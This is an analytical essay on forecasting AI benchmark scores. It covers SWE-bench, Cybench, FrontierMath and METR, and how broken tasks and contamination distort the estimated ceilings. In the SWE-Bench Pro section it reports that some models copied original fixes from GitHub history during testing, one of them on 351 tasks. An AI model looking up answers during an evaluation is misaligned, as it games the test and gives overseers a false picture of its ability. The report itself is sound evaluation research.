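The median forecast for Cybench erred in the opposite direction. At 62%, it was 20 points too low, and so far below any plausible ceiling that the choice of ceiling hardly matters. The starting score was also wrong here. Respondents saw a best score of 35%, but the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1, which AI Digest didn't know at the time. Starting from 45%, the progress implied by the median forecast would have led to 71% with a ceiling of 1, or 70% with a ceiling of 0.90. The old starting score therefore accounts for roughly nine of the 20 points.

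The other eleven came from underestimating the speed. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen explanations and found two likely reasons. Some respondents judged by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating the trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

The curve from Pimpale's team, which had a ceiling of 1 on both benchmarks, predicted 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench, so its errors were almost the same as the survey's. The two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were one point apart, even though the survey respondents partly believed in a 90% ceiling and the curve didn't include one. This makes it unlikely that the supposed ceiling caused the miss.

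Individual results also suggest that speed was the main disagreement. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer, a member of the project's staff, came 10th out of 413 in the survey. Vollmer's worst question relative to other forecasters was SWE-bench Verified, where expecting fast progress made the forecast too high. The same expectation helped the project's named staff do particularly well on Cybench.

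### The scores of 2026

At the start of 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified seemed to have stalled. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* lists slightly lower scores for two later models, 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A curve fitted to scores from that period could easily have levelled off in the low eighties. In February, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and leakage of the problems into training data.

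Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%.

| Date | Best single-attempt score | Problems failed, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of December 2024 | 55% | 225 |
| End of December 2024 | 62% | 190 |
| Mid-2025 | 70% | 150 |
| End of 2025 | 80.9% | 96 |
| Spring 2026 | 93.9% | 31 |
| June 2026 | 95.5% | 23 |
| July 2026 | 96.0% | 20 |

The June score is from Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a score of 95% for Claude Fable 5, the public version. The July score is from Claude Opus 5. Anthropic averaged its score, and those of both June models, over five trials.

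Pimpale's team had forecast 90% for around March 2026, so its date was close even though its forecast for January was six points too high. This was partly luck, because scores rose more slowly than the curve in 2025 and then caught up in one jump. A forecaster who had corrected the curve at the end of 2025, using the actual speed and a ceiling of 1, would have moved the date to October and been further off.

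The jump also appeared on related tests where scores were further below the maximum. *SWE-bench*, a reference page on this family of benchmarks, compares Claude Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview on four versions.

| Version | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 1.30 |
| Pro (harder problems) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 1.12 |
| Multilingual (nine programming languages) | 77.8% | 87.3% | 0.67 |
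| Multimodal (problems with images) | 27.1% | 59.0% | 1.35 |

With a ceiling of 1, the gain on Verified is about the same size as the gains on Pro and Multimodal, but with a ceiling of 0.95 it would be 2.71, twice as large as on any of the other tests. This suggests that the ceiling on Verified is nearer to 1 than to 0.95, but the evidence is weak because the four tests may not respond equally to a better model.

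The scores themselves are firmer evidence. They had passed the assumed asymptotes of 0.90 and 0.92 by spring, and Claude Mythos 5 passed 0.95 in June. The Metaculus forecasters who predicted 94.2% were much too early, but their range for 2025 covers every record from 2026. The scores are still consistent with any ceiling from 0.96 to 1.00. The rise from 95.5% to 96.0% is only two or three problems, too few to show whether the curve is flattening towards 0.97 or still heading for 1.00. A model may also pass a faulty problem because it saw the answer in training, so a score of 96% doesn't prove that 96% of the problems are sound.

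Differences in test setup are large compared with the four points that remain. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffolding, testing environments and limits on text length in February 2026. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 problems, which could change a model's score by up to 3.2 points, although models had already solved 11 of the 16 in earlier runs.

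Projected dates for higher thresholds now depend on the assumed ceiling in the same way. A logistic curve through 80.9% at the start of 2026 and 96.0% in late July reaches 98% in October 2026 if the ceiling is 1.00, in late December if it is 0.985, and never if it is 0.98. Developers may not publish the scores needed to tell which ceiling is right. Anthropic left SWE-bench Verified out of its summary table for Claude Opus 5 and gave the 96.0% only in the text. In November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compared eight coding models on five benchmarks other than SWE-bench Verified, with best scores ranging from 47% to 77%.

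## Scores above the estimated ceiling: two audits of SWE-bench tests

In 2026 OpenAI published counts of the broken tasks in two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Subtracting the broken tasks from the total, as with MMLU's faulty questions, gives noise ceilings of about 84% for Verified and 70% for Pro. Models have since reached 97% on Verified, and one had already scored 80.3% on Pro when OpenAI published its count. Scores seem to exceed the ceilings partly because the audits counted too many tasks as broken, and partly because models can pass tasks on which a correct solution ought to fail.

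### How hidden tests grade a fix

Each task starts from a bug report or feature request that the developers of a public software project have already resolved. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once a patch solves the problem. The other passes on the old code and should keep passing, which shows that the patch broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

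The tests also come from the project. The person who wrote the original fix usually wrote them to check that fix, so a different but correct fix can fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, sorts the main faults into four kinds.

Overly strict tests check details that the task doesn't specify. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the February audit of the older benchmark, gives an example from the code-checking tool pylint. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A patch that solves the problem without using that name fails.

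An underspecified prompt leaves out something the tests require. In one task from the mathematics library sympy, the description covers one bug, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests check all three. A misleading prompt contradicts the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose prompt specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two.

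Lax tests, by contrast, let incomplete patches pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires adding a cache, a store of recent results. The tests only check what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

Lax tests don't lower the noise ceiling, because a correct patch still passes them, but the other three faults do. A single count of broken tasks includes both kinds, so subtracting it from 100% puts the ceiling too low.

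### SWE-bench Verified: 82 flawed tasks

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the ones that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the task description did not mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

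That comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, which implies a ceiling of 83.6% if no model can pass them. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard. Applying it would put the ceiling at 41%, but o3 alone consistently solved the other 362 tasks, or 72% of the benchmark. Some of those 362 probably have faulty tests too, but o3 passed them anyway, so they don't lower scores much.

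A ceiling of 83.6% looked plausible in February, when scores had stalled near 81%. A forecaster who used it as the asymptote would have ruled out the 93.9% that Claude Mythos Preview scored in April. A commenter in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum thread about the model, had been unsure that such a score was possible.

Scores have risen further since. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, a point above Anthropic's own figure, and models from four other developers above 95%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in that run, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

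A year earlier, Epoch AI had estimated a lower error rate. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions to the benchmark's public leaderboard had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the five had solved gave 10%. They published a range of 5–10%, which implies a ceiling of 90–95%.

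The difference from OpenAI's 16.4% comes mainly from the verdicts on individual tasks. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were invalid, that would be 48 tasks, or just under 10% of the benchmark, the top of Epoch AI's range. Chance explains some of the gap, since a sample of 40 leaves the 35% uncertain by about 14 points either way, but OpenAI's 59.4% is outside that margin. Brand and Denain say they judged strictly to get an upper bound, so leniency on their part is unlikely to explain the gap. Experienced people evidently disagree about whether some tasks are unfair or just hard.

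A check by METR suggests that the tests have fewer faults. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three projects in Verified reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task. But 27 tasks is a small sample, and maintainers are strict. They rejected about a third of the original human fixes when shown them again. Many of the failed patches also came from older models, which make more real mistakes.

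Even the lowest of these estimates, an error rate of 5%, would put the ceiling at 95%, and several models have scored above that.

### SWE-Bench Pro: a score ten points too high

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-Bench Pro scores instead. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after auditing that benchmark as well. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgment, which led to a count of 200 broken tasks. In the other, five software engineers assessed each task and found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken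 tasks it missed would add to these figures.

An independent auditor reviewed the whole set and reported on an online forum that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. Some of these tests required the exact class names used in the original fix.

The best score at the time of OpenAI's audit was 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. It belonged to Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At that score, the model solved 587 tasks and failed 144. To find the smallest number of broken tasks it could have passed, the next table assumes that all 144 failures were on broken tasks.

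| Estimate | Broken tasks | Ceiling by subtraction | Broken tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, human reviewers | 249 (34.1%) | 65.9% | 105 (42%) |
| OpenAI, overall | about 219 (30%) | 70% | 75 (34%) |
| OpenAI, agent-assisted | 200 (27.4%) | 72.6% | 56 (28%) |
| Independent audit, high end | about 175 (24%) | 76% | 31 (18%) |
| Independent audit, low end | about 110 (15%) | 85% | 0 |

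If OpenAI's overall estimate is right, the model passed at least a third of the broken tasks, and more if it failed any sound ones. The model could have failed every broken task only if the true share of broken tasks is near the low end of the independent audit's estimate.

Lax tests account for part of the excess. They were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Without those tasks, the faulty shares are 23.3% and 24.6%, so OpenAI's two estimates of faults that make correct patches fail are close to each other and to the top of the independent range. The ceiling rises to between 75% and 77%. The model must still have passed at least 26 to 36 of the remaining faulty tasks, or 15–20% of them. The correction is rough because the engineers often found several faults in one task.

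The share of lax tests may be higher than OpenAI found. In February, another forum author audited 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and reported that lenient tests were the most common problem and that many tests barely checked the requested feature.

Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, have since produced the largest count of faulty tasks. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) to make a corrected version of the benchmark. Subtracting all 480 doesn't give a valid ceiling, because a fault can be worth fixing even if it doesn't fail every correct patch. The result would be 34%, less than half of what Claude Fable 5 had already scored. About half of the 480 tasks had problems in the grading software or its environment. For example, some grading scripts ran a project's entire test suite and could run out of memory, so the same correct patch could pass on one run and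 fail on another.

### How models pass broken tasks

The calculation needs one more quantity, the chance that a perfectly able system passes a broken task. If b is the share of tasks that are broken and p is that chance, averaged over the broken tasks, the noise ceiling is

C = (1 − b) + b × p

Subtracting b from 100% assumes that p is zero. With OpenAI's estimate of 16.4% for b on Verified, the ceiling is 83.6% if p is 0, 91.8% if p is 0.5, and 97.0% if p is 0.82. An audit estimates b by having people read tasks and tests, but it gives little information about p, which depends on how well a solver can work out what the task description omits.

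The surrounding code often resolves an ambiguity. For example, a developer choosing the wording of an error message can look at the project's other messages. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the code so that they could distinguish ambiguities that nearby code would resolve from those that nothing would resolve. But reviewers can underestimate how much a good model will infer, and a stronger model will infer more.

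Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI models read each task's description and tests and flag the task if a reasonable correct fix could fail. On tasks that earlier audits had already classified, the judging models caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The tests in the wrongly flagged tasks do require details that the description leaves open, such as a particular order for a list, yet nearly all the top submissions passed them. The models that wrote those submissions tended to make the same choice as the original programmer without being told.

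The judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 23%. The 30 best submissions on the public leaderboard passed 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in the Vals AI run, so it passed at least 102 of the 117 flagged tasks, or 87%. The tests hadn't changed, so newer models have become much better at meeting requirements that the tasks don't state.

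Dan and colleagues' repairs give more direct evidence about Pro. They describe 27 tasks whose instructions they corrected. For 18 of these, every model setup they had tried on the old version failed, so at least one setup had passed each of the other nine despite the fault. Nine of 27 is also a third, but this count pools several setups, and a single model would have passed fewer.

A model that has memorized a task's original fix from training can pass where a perfectly able system that had never seen the fix would fail. It can therefore score above the noise ceiling even if the ceiling is correct. SWE-bench tasks are especially vulnerable to this because the projects, their discussions and their fixes are all public.

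OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. A developer working on the bug at the time couldn't have known this, because the parameter didn't exist yet.

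OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, recalled the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't publish an overall rate, so they don't show how much this affected the models' scores.

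The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix. But some models looked up the answers to Pro during the test. Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June because some models had copied the solution from a project's history of changes. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the original fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds. The other 114 tasks account for nearly 16 percentage points, more than the ten-point gap between 70% and 80.3%. Dan and colleagues don't name the model, so it is unclear whether copying contributed to Claude Fable 5's score.

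If models pass broken tasks by reading the surrounding code, the noise ceiling was higher than the audit implied, and forecasters should raise the asymptote. If models pass by remembering or copying, the ceiling for honest solutions is unchanged, but published scores can still exceed it. In both cases, a curve that levels off at one minus the fault rate will underestimate the scores that developers publish.

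### Whether scores above the ceiling measure skill

OpenAI concluded in February that improvements on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world programming, and increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. On this view, the noise ceiling was a real limit on what the test could measure, and models passed it only by getting better at something other than real-world programming.

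Aggarwal and Hu's main experiment supports part of this. They collected 2,186 failed patches for flagged tasks from the top 30 submissions. Each patch had failed only the tests for the new fix and had broken nothing else. An AI model then loosened the tests, keeping the requirements that the task description supports, and 61% of the patches passed. Some of those passes mean little, since loosening any test lets wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu made the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed.

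The gap between 61% and 29% suggests that many of the original patches were correct. Counting every newly passing patch as solved would raise each submission's score by 33 to 60 tasks (median 45, or nine percentage points). This is an upper bound, but older models were probably better programmers than their scores indicated. If so, part of the later rise on Verified, from about 81% to 97%, came from matching unstated details that the tests check, on problems that earlier models could already solve.

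Results on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro show that the models also have the skill to solve the tasks. Dan and colleagues added missing requirements to the instructions, almost never changed the tests, and blocked all network access except to the service that runs the model. Each corrected task went back in only after a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its fix, solved it from the text alone. All the leading systems now solved 15 of the 18 tasks that every setup had failed before. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, failing four, so looking up answers can't fully explain its high scores on the flawed benchmarks. The team notes that blocking the network doesn't stop a model from remembering a fix it saw in training.

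Scores below the noise ceiling can also reflect more than skill. METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for Verified tasks, from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected the original human fixes. Some objections were about style, but others were that the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem. All five models scored below 83.6%, so the tests were accepting patches that maintainers would reject at scores well under the estimated ceiling. METR adds that the models couldn't respond to feedback, as a human contributor would, so the result isn't evidence of a limit on their abilities.

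Nobody yet knows how much of the excess comes from inference and how much from memory. To find out, Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for the unstated details of flagged tasks, with and without access to the project's code, and comparing models released at different times. A model that can supply a name like edit_only from the bug report alone has most likely seen the fix, while one that also needs the code is probably inferring the name.

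## A ceiling that moved when the errors were fixed: FrontierMath

Nobody repaired the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, so it is hard to tell how far they held scores down. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, scores can be compared before and after errors were fixed. Its publisher, Epoch AI, thought in 2024 that about 5% of the problems had errors. In June 2026 it released a second version that corrected or removed 42% of the problems, and scores rose sharply. The 5% estimate suggested an asymptote of 0.95, which was much too high for the first version and has turned out too low for the second.

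### Expert problems with answers that a program checks

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark in November 2024, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. The problems are original and unpublished, and a specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Each has a definite answer, such as a large integer or a symbolic expression. The model can run Python code while it works, and submits a short program that returns its answer. A script compares that answer with the key and gives one point for a match and zero otherwise, regardless of the reasoning.

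The problem writers chose answers that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing. Guessing alone would therefore score close to zero, and a model would rarely match an incorrect answer in the key by luck.

FrontierMath's Tier 1 is roughly at the level of hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles early doctoral research, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, in which each problem condenses several weeks of a mathematician's research. The benchmark then had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published 12 of them as examples and scores models on the rest.

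The six models tested at launch each solved less than 2% of the problems, and people expected AI to take years to solve the harder tiers. As henry recounts, the mathematician Terence Tao thought Tier 3 might remain unsolved for several years, and Epoch AI wrote on its sample problems page that AI might not solve some of Tier 4 for decades.

### From 1 problem in 20 to 42%

Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem before release. A second review, of a random subsample, found errors in about 5% of problems, a rate Besiroglu and colleagues considered comparable to that of other major benchmarks. Epoch AI later gave its original estimate as 7%. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate.

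Then OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI began its own audit. henry reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for possible errors and that mathematicians checked each result. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch AI released the corrected benchmark on 12 June. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. In total, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%.

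| Date | Estimated share with errors | Basis | Ceiling by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | about 5% | second review of a random subsample | 95% |
| October 2025 | 10% | cautious allowance; 2% known | 90% |
| May 2026 | about a third | flags from the AI-assisted review | 67% |
| June 2026 | 42% | problems corrected or removed | 58% |

The early reviewers probably missed many errors because the problems are so hard. Someone who would need days to solve a problem can easily overlook an error in its official solution. By 2026 models could work out many of the answers, and when a strong model's answer differs from the key, a human reviewer knows which problem to check. If this explanation is right, error estimates for very hard benchmarks are least reliable early on, when forecasters have few scores and rely most on those estimates.

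### The wrong ceiling for a curve

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 had two scores on Tiers 1–3: 2% in November 2024, about what the first models scored, and 38% a year later, Gemini 3 Pro's score. As with the invented benchmark earlier, two scores can't determine the asymptote, so the forecaster has to choose it.

| Assumed asymptote | Score halfway through the year | Months from 38% to 55% | Months from 38% to 70% |
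|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.58 | 12% | 7 | never |

The two curves stay close together during the year they were fitted to, so the forecaster would have had no reason to doubt a ceiling of 0.95 from the scores, and the published error rate also supported it. But on a test with a ceiling of 0.58, the forecast of 70% within five months could not come true, however good the models became.

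Epoch AI forecast a score of 70% for the first half of 2026. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 of the corrected version. A model that solved 87% of the sound problems in version 1 and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 50%. So the forecast was right about models' abilities, but it would probably have been wrong about their scores on version 1, the test it was made for.

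All this assumes that models could not pass the faulty problems, but on the SWE-bench tests, models often passed tasks that auditors had called broken.

### The same models on both versions

*The Epoch Brief* (2026), the Epoch AI newsletter that announced version 2, describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that all scores are higher in the new version. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the technology consultancy Digital Applied, gives Tier 4 scores on both versions for two systems. Version 1 has 48 private Tier 4 problems, and version 2 has 41.

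| System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, at a very high effort setting | 35.4% (17 problems) | 72.5% (about 30 problems) |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 problems) | 75.6% (31 problems) |

A rough test is to assume that each system did equally well both times on the problems that Epoch AI left unchanged. Any extra problems solved in version 2 must then be among the 12 corrected ones. The co-mathematician solved 31 problems in version 2, so at least 19 of them had been sound from the start. It solved 23 in version 1, so at most four of those could have been among the 17 to 19 faulty problems. The same calculation leaves none for GPT-5.5, which would have reached only 29 in version 2 even if it had failed every faulty problem in version 1 and solved all 12 after correction.

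Both comparisons are imperfect. The co-mathematician's first run had no limit on computation, unlike those of the other models, and a single run on 41 problems has a sampling error of about seven points. GPT-5.5's jump is slightly larger than the corrections can explain, so chance or a change of settings must have contributed. Still, if the models had passed a third or more of the faulty problems, as they did on the coding tests, it would take a lot of noise to hide it.

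GPT-5.5 also seems to have solved nearly all the corrected problems, though it had solved only about 57% of the sound ones in version 1 if it passed none of the faulty ones. This may be because GPT-5.5 was one of the two models Epoch AI used to screen the problems, and a model is most likely to flag a wrong answer key when it can solve the problem. The corrected problems would then be easier than average for it. This is also why rescaling old scores by a known error rate wouldn't have predicted the new ones. Dividing 35.4% by 0.95 gives 37%, and even dividing by the true sound share of Tier 4, 0.62, gives only 57%.

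Two earlier repairs show how a fault could deny a model credit for a correct answer. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI found a grading error in one Tier 4 problem in January 2026. Regrading the old answers showed that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved it. Epoch AI also fixed the wording of a public example problem and noted that several models had correctly answered the misstated version.

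As on the coding tests, though, a model can pass a faulty problem by guessing what the writer meant or by having seen the answer. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in version 1 of Tier 4, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Leaked answers would have raised the scores of OpenAI's models on the 28, but the models did no better on those problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of them and 50% of the withheld ones. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, a difference that Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* calls statistically insignificant.

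The corrections had little effect on the order of the models. Epoch AI calls the rankings on the two versions similar, and the co-mathematician stayed ahead of GPT-5.5, although its lead shrank from about 13 points to 3. The order held because faulty problems that nobody can pass lower every model's score by roughly the same proportion. Using the flawed version to choose between two models in 2025 therefore did little harm, but it could have badly misled anyone forecasting when scores would reach 70%. Combining scores from the two versions into one record would also mislead forecasters, because GPT-5.5's score is twice as high on version 2 and the increase would look like sudden progress.

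### Counting the problems solved at least once

Eight months before the corrections, Epoch AI looked for a ceiling by counting how many of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least one model had solved at least once, rather than by fitting a growth curve over time (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 2025). The highest score on a single run was 29%. Epoch AI reasoned that if a model solves a problem even once, later models will probably learn to solve it reliably, so the count gives a preview of future scores.

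Pass@N is the share of problems solved at least once in N runs. On some benchmarks it grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the number of runs adds the same amount. If that continued, pass@N would eventually approach 100%. Epoch AI tested this with 32 runs of GPT-5, and also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, a system that can search the web.

| Runs | GPT-5 | Gain from doubling, in points | ChatGPT Agent | Gain from doubling, in points |
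|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

Each gain was about one percentage point smaller than the one before. If that pattern continued, GPT-5 would gain another half a point and then nothing, so its total would stay below 50%. ChatGPT Agent would gain about another six points.

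Epoch AI then pooled these runs with 79 others from various models. Together, the runs solved 165 problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it could search the web.

To get from 57% to an upper limit, Epoch AI added the further gains it expected from GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, assuming the two models' newly solved problems would not overlap. These gains came to about seven points, for a total of 64%. It had no good way to extrapolate the mixed group of other models, so it assumed they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent, which brought the total to 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that the models of the time probably could not solve the remaining 20%.

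Epoch AI acknowledged that this was rough. A slowly rising curve can look flat, and a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts can look impossible after 32. To check for missed successes, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

The corrections undermine the last step of the argument most. Between 162 and 172 of the 290 private problems needed no repair (the exact number depends on how many of the ten public problems Epoch AI corrected). If no model could pass a faulty problem, the 165 solved problems included nearly all the sound ones, and almost no sound problems remained that could be out of reach. GPT-5 alone would have solved about 80% of the sound problems at least once. The hundred extra attempts at each of the ten unsolved problems would also have been wasted, because most or all of those problems would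 have had faults.

More likely, the 165 included some faulty problems. Models had solved a larger share of the easier tiers than of the harder ones. If they had solved every sound problem, the harder tiers would have to contain a larger share of faulty problems. But Epoch AI corrected or removed 38% of Tier 4 and 43% of Tiers 1–3, so the harder problems don't seem to have had more faults. If models had instead solved 90% of the sound problems, about 15 of the 165 would be faulty, roughly an eighth of all the faulty problems.

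The formula from the previous section, C = (1 − b) + b × p, puts the ceiling of version 1 between 62% and 66%, given a fault rate of 42% and a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.2. That is somewhat above the 58% from simple subtraction, but far below 95%. The pass rate is a guess based on little evidence, but even a rate of one-third would put the ceiling at only 72%.

Epoch AI's upper limit of 70% was therefore a reasonable estimate of how high scores on version 1 could go, but partly for the wrong reason. Epoch AI meant it to describe what the models of October 2025 could solve, but much of the flattening in the table probably came from errors in the test. Extra attempts don't help a model on a problem it can't solve or on one with a wrong answer key. Repeated runs look the same in both cases, so people had to check the problems to tell them apart.

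### Scores on version 2

Claude Fable 5 had the top scores at the June release, 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Digital Applied reported that GPT-5.5 Pro matched it within the margin of error on Tiers 1–3. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which is 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%).

The rise since June came from better models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) page lists no changes to the problems between June and December.

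Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, so models have now solved every problem in the tier at least once, about 14 months after the tier's launch. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 on version 1, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once. henry quotes Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, as saying that models usually look for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

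Error estimates had twice been wrong, but the full count shows that each answer key in Tier 4 matches an answer some model can produce. Since the answers are nearly impossible to guess, the keys are very probably right, so the noise ceiling of Tier 4 is close to 1.00. An audit that starts from models' disagreements with the key would miss a mistake that the models share with the writer, but such mistakes wouldn't lower scores.

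*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a harder test that Epoch AI already has. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four systems settled none. The test has no answer key that could be wrong, although someone could mistranslate a conjecture into Lean. Its practical ceiling is unknown because nobody had solved the problems when Adamczewski and Bloom chose them.

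## A plateau fitted too early: METR's time horizons

Even the hardest version of FrontierMath has a maximum score, 68 conjectures out of 68, but METR's time horizon has none. It measures the length of task a model can complete, in hours of human work. Any ceiling in a curve fitted to METR's results therefore has to come from the data alone. In February 2026 three researchers fitted a curve with a ceiling of a little over three hours, but by November the best model's horizon was about a working week.

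### From pass rates to hours

METR first has skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It relies on estimates for tasks without a usable human time. The original suite had 170 tasks. One of the shortest is to pick the shell script out of four files, which takes 3 seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

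p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half.

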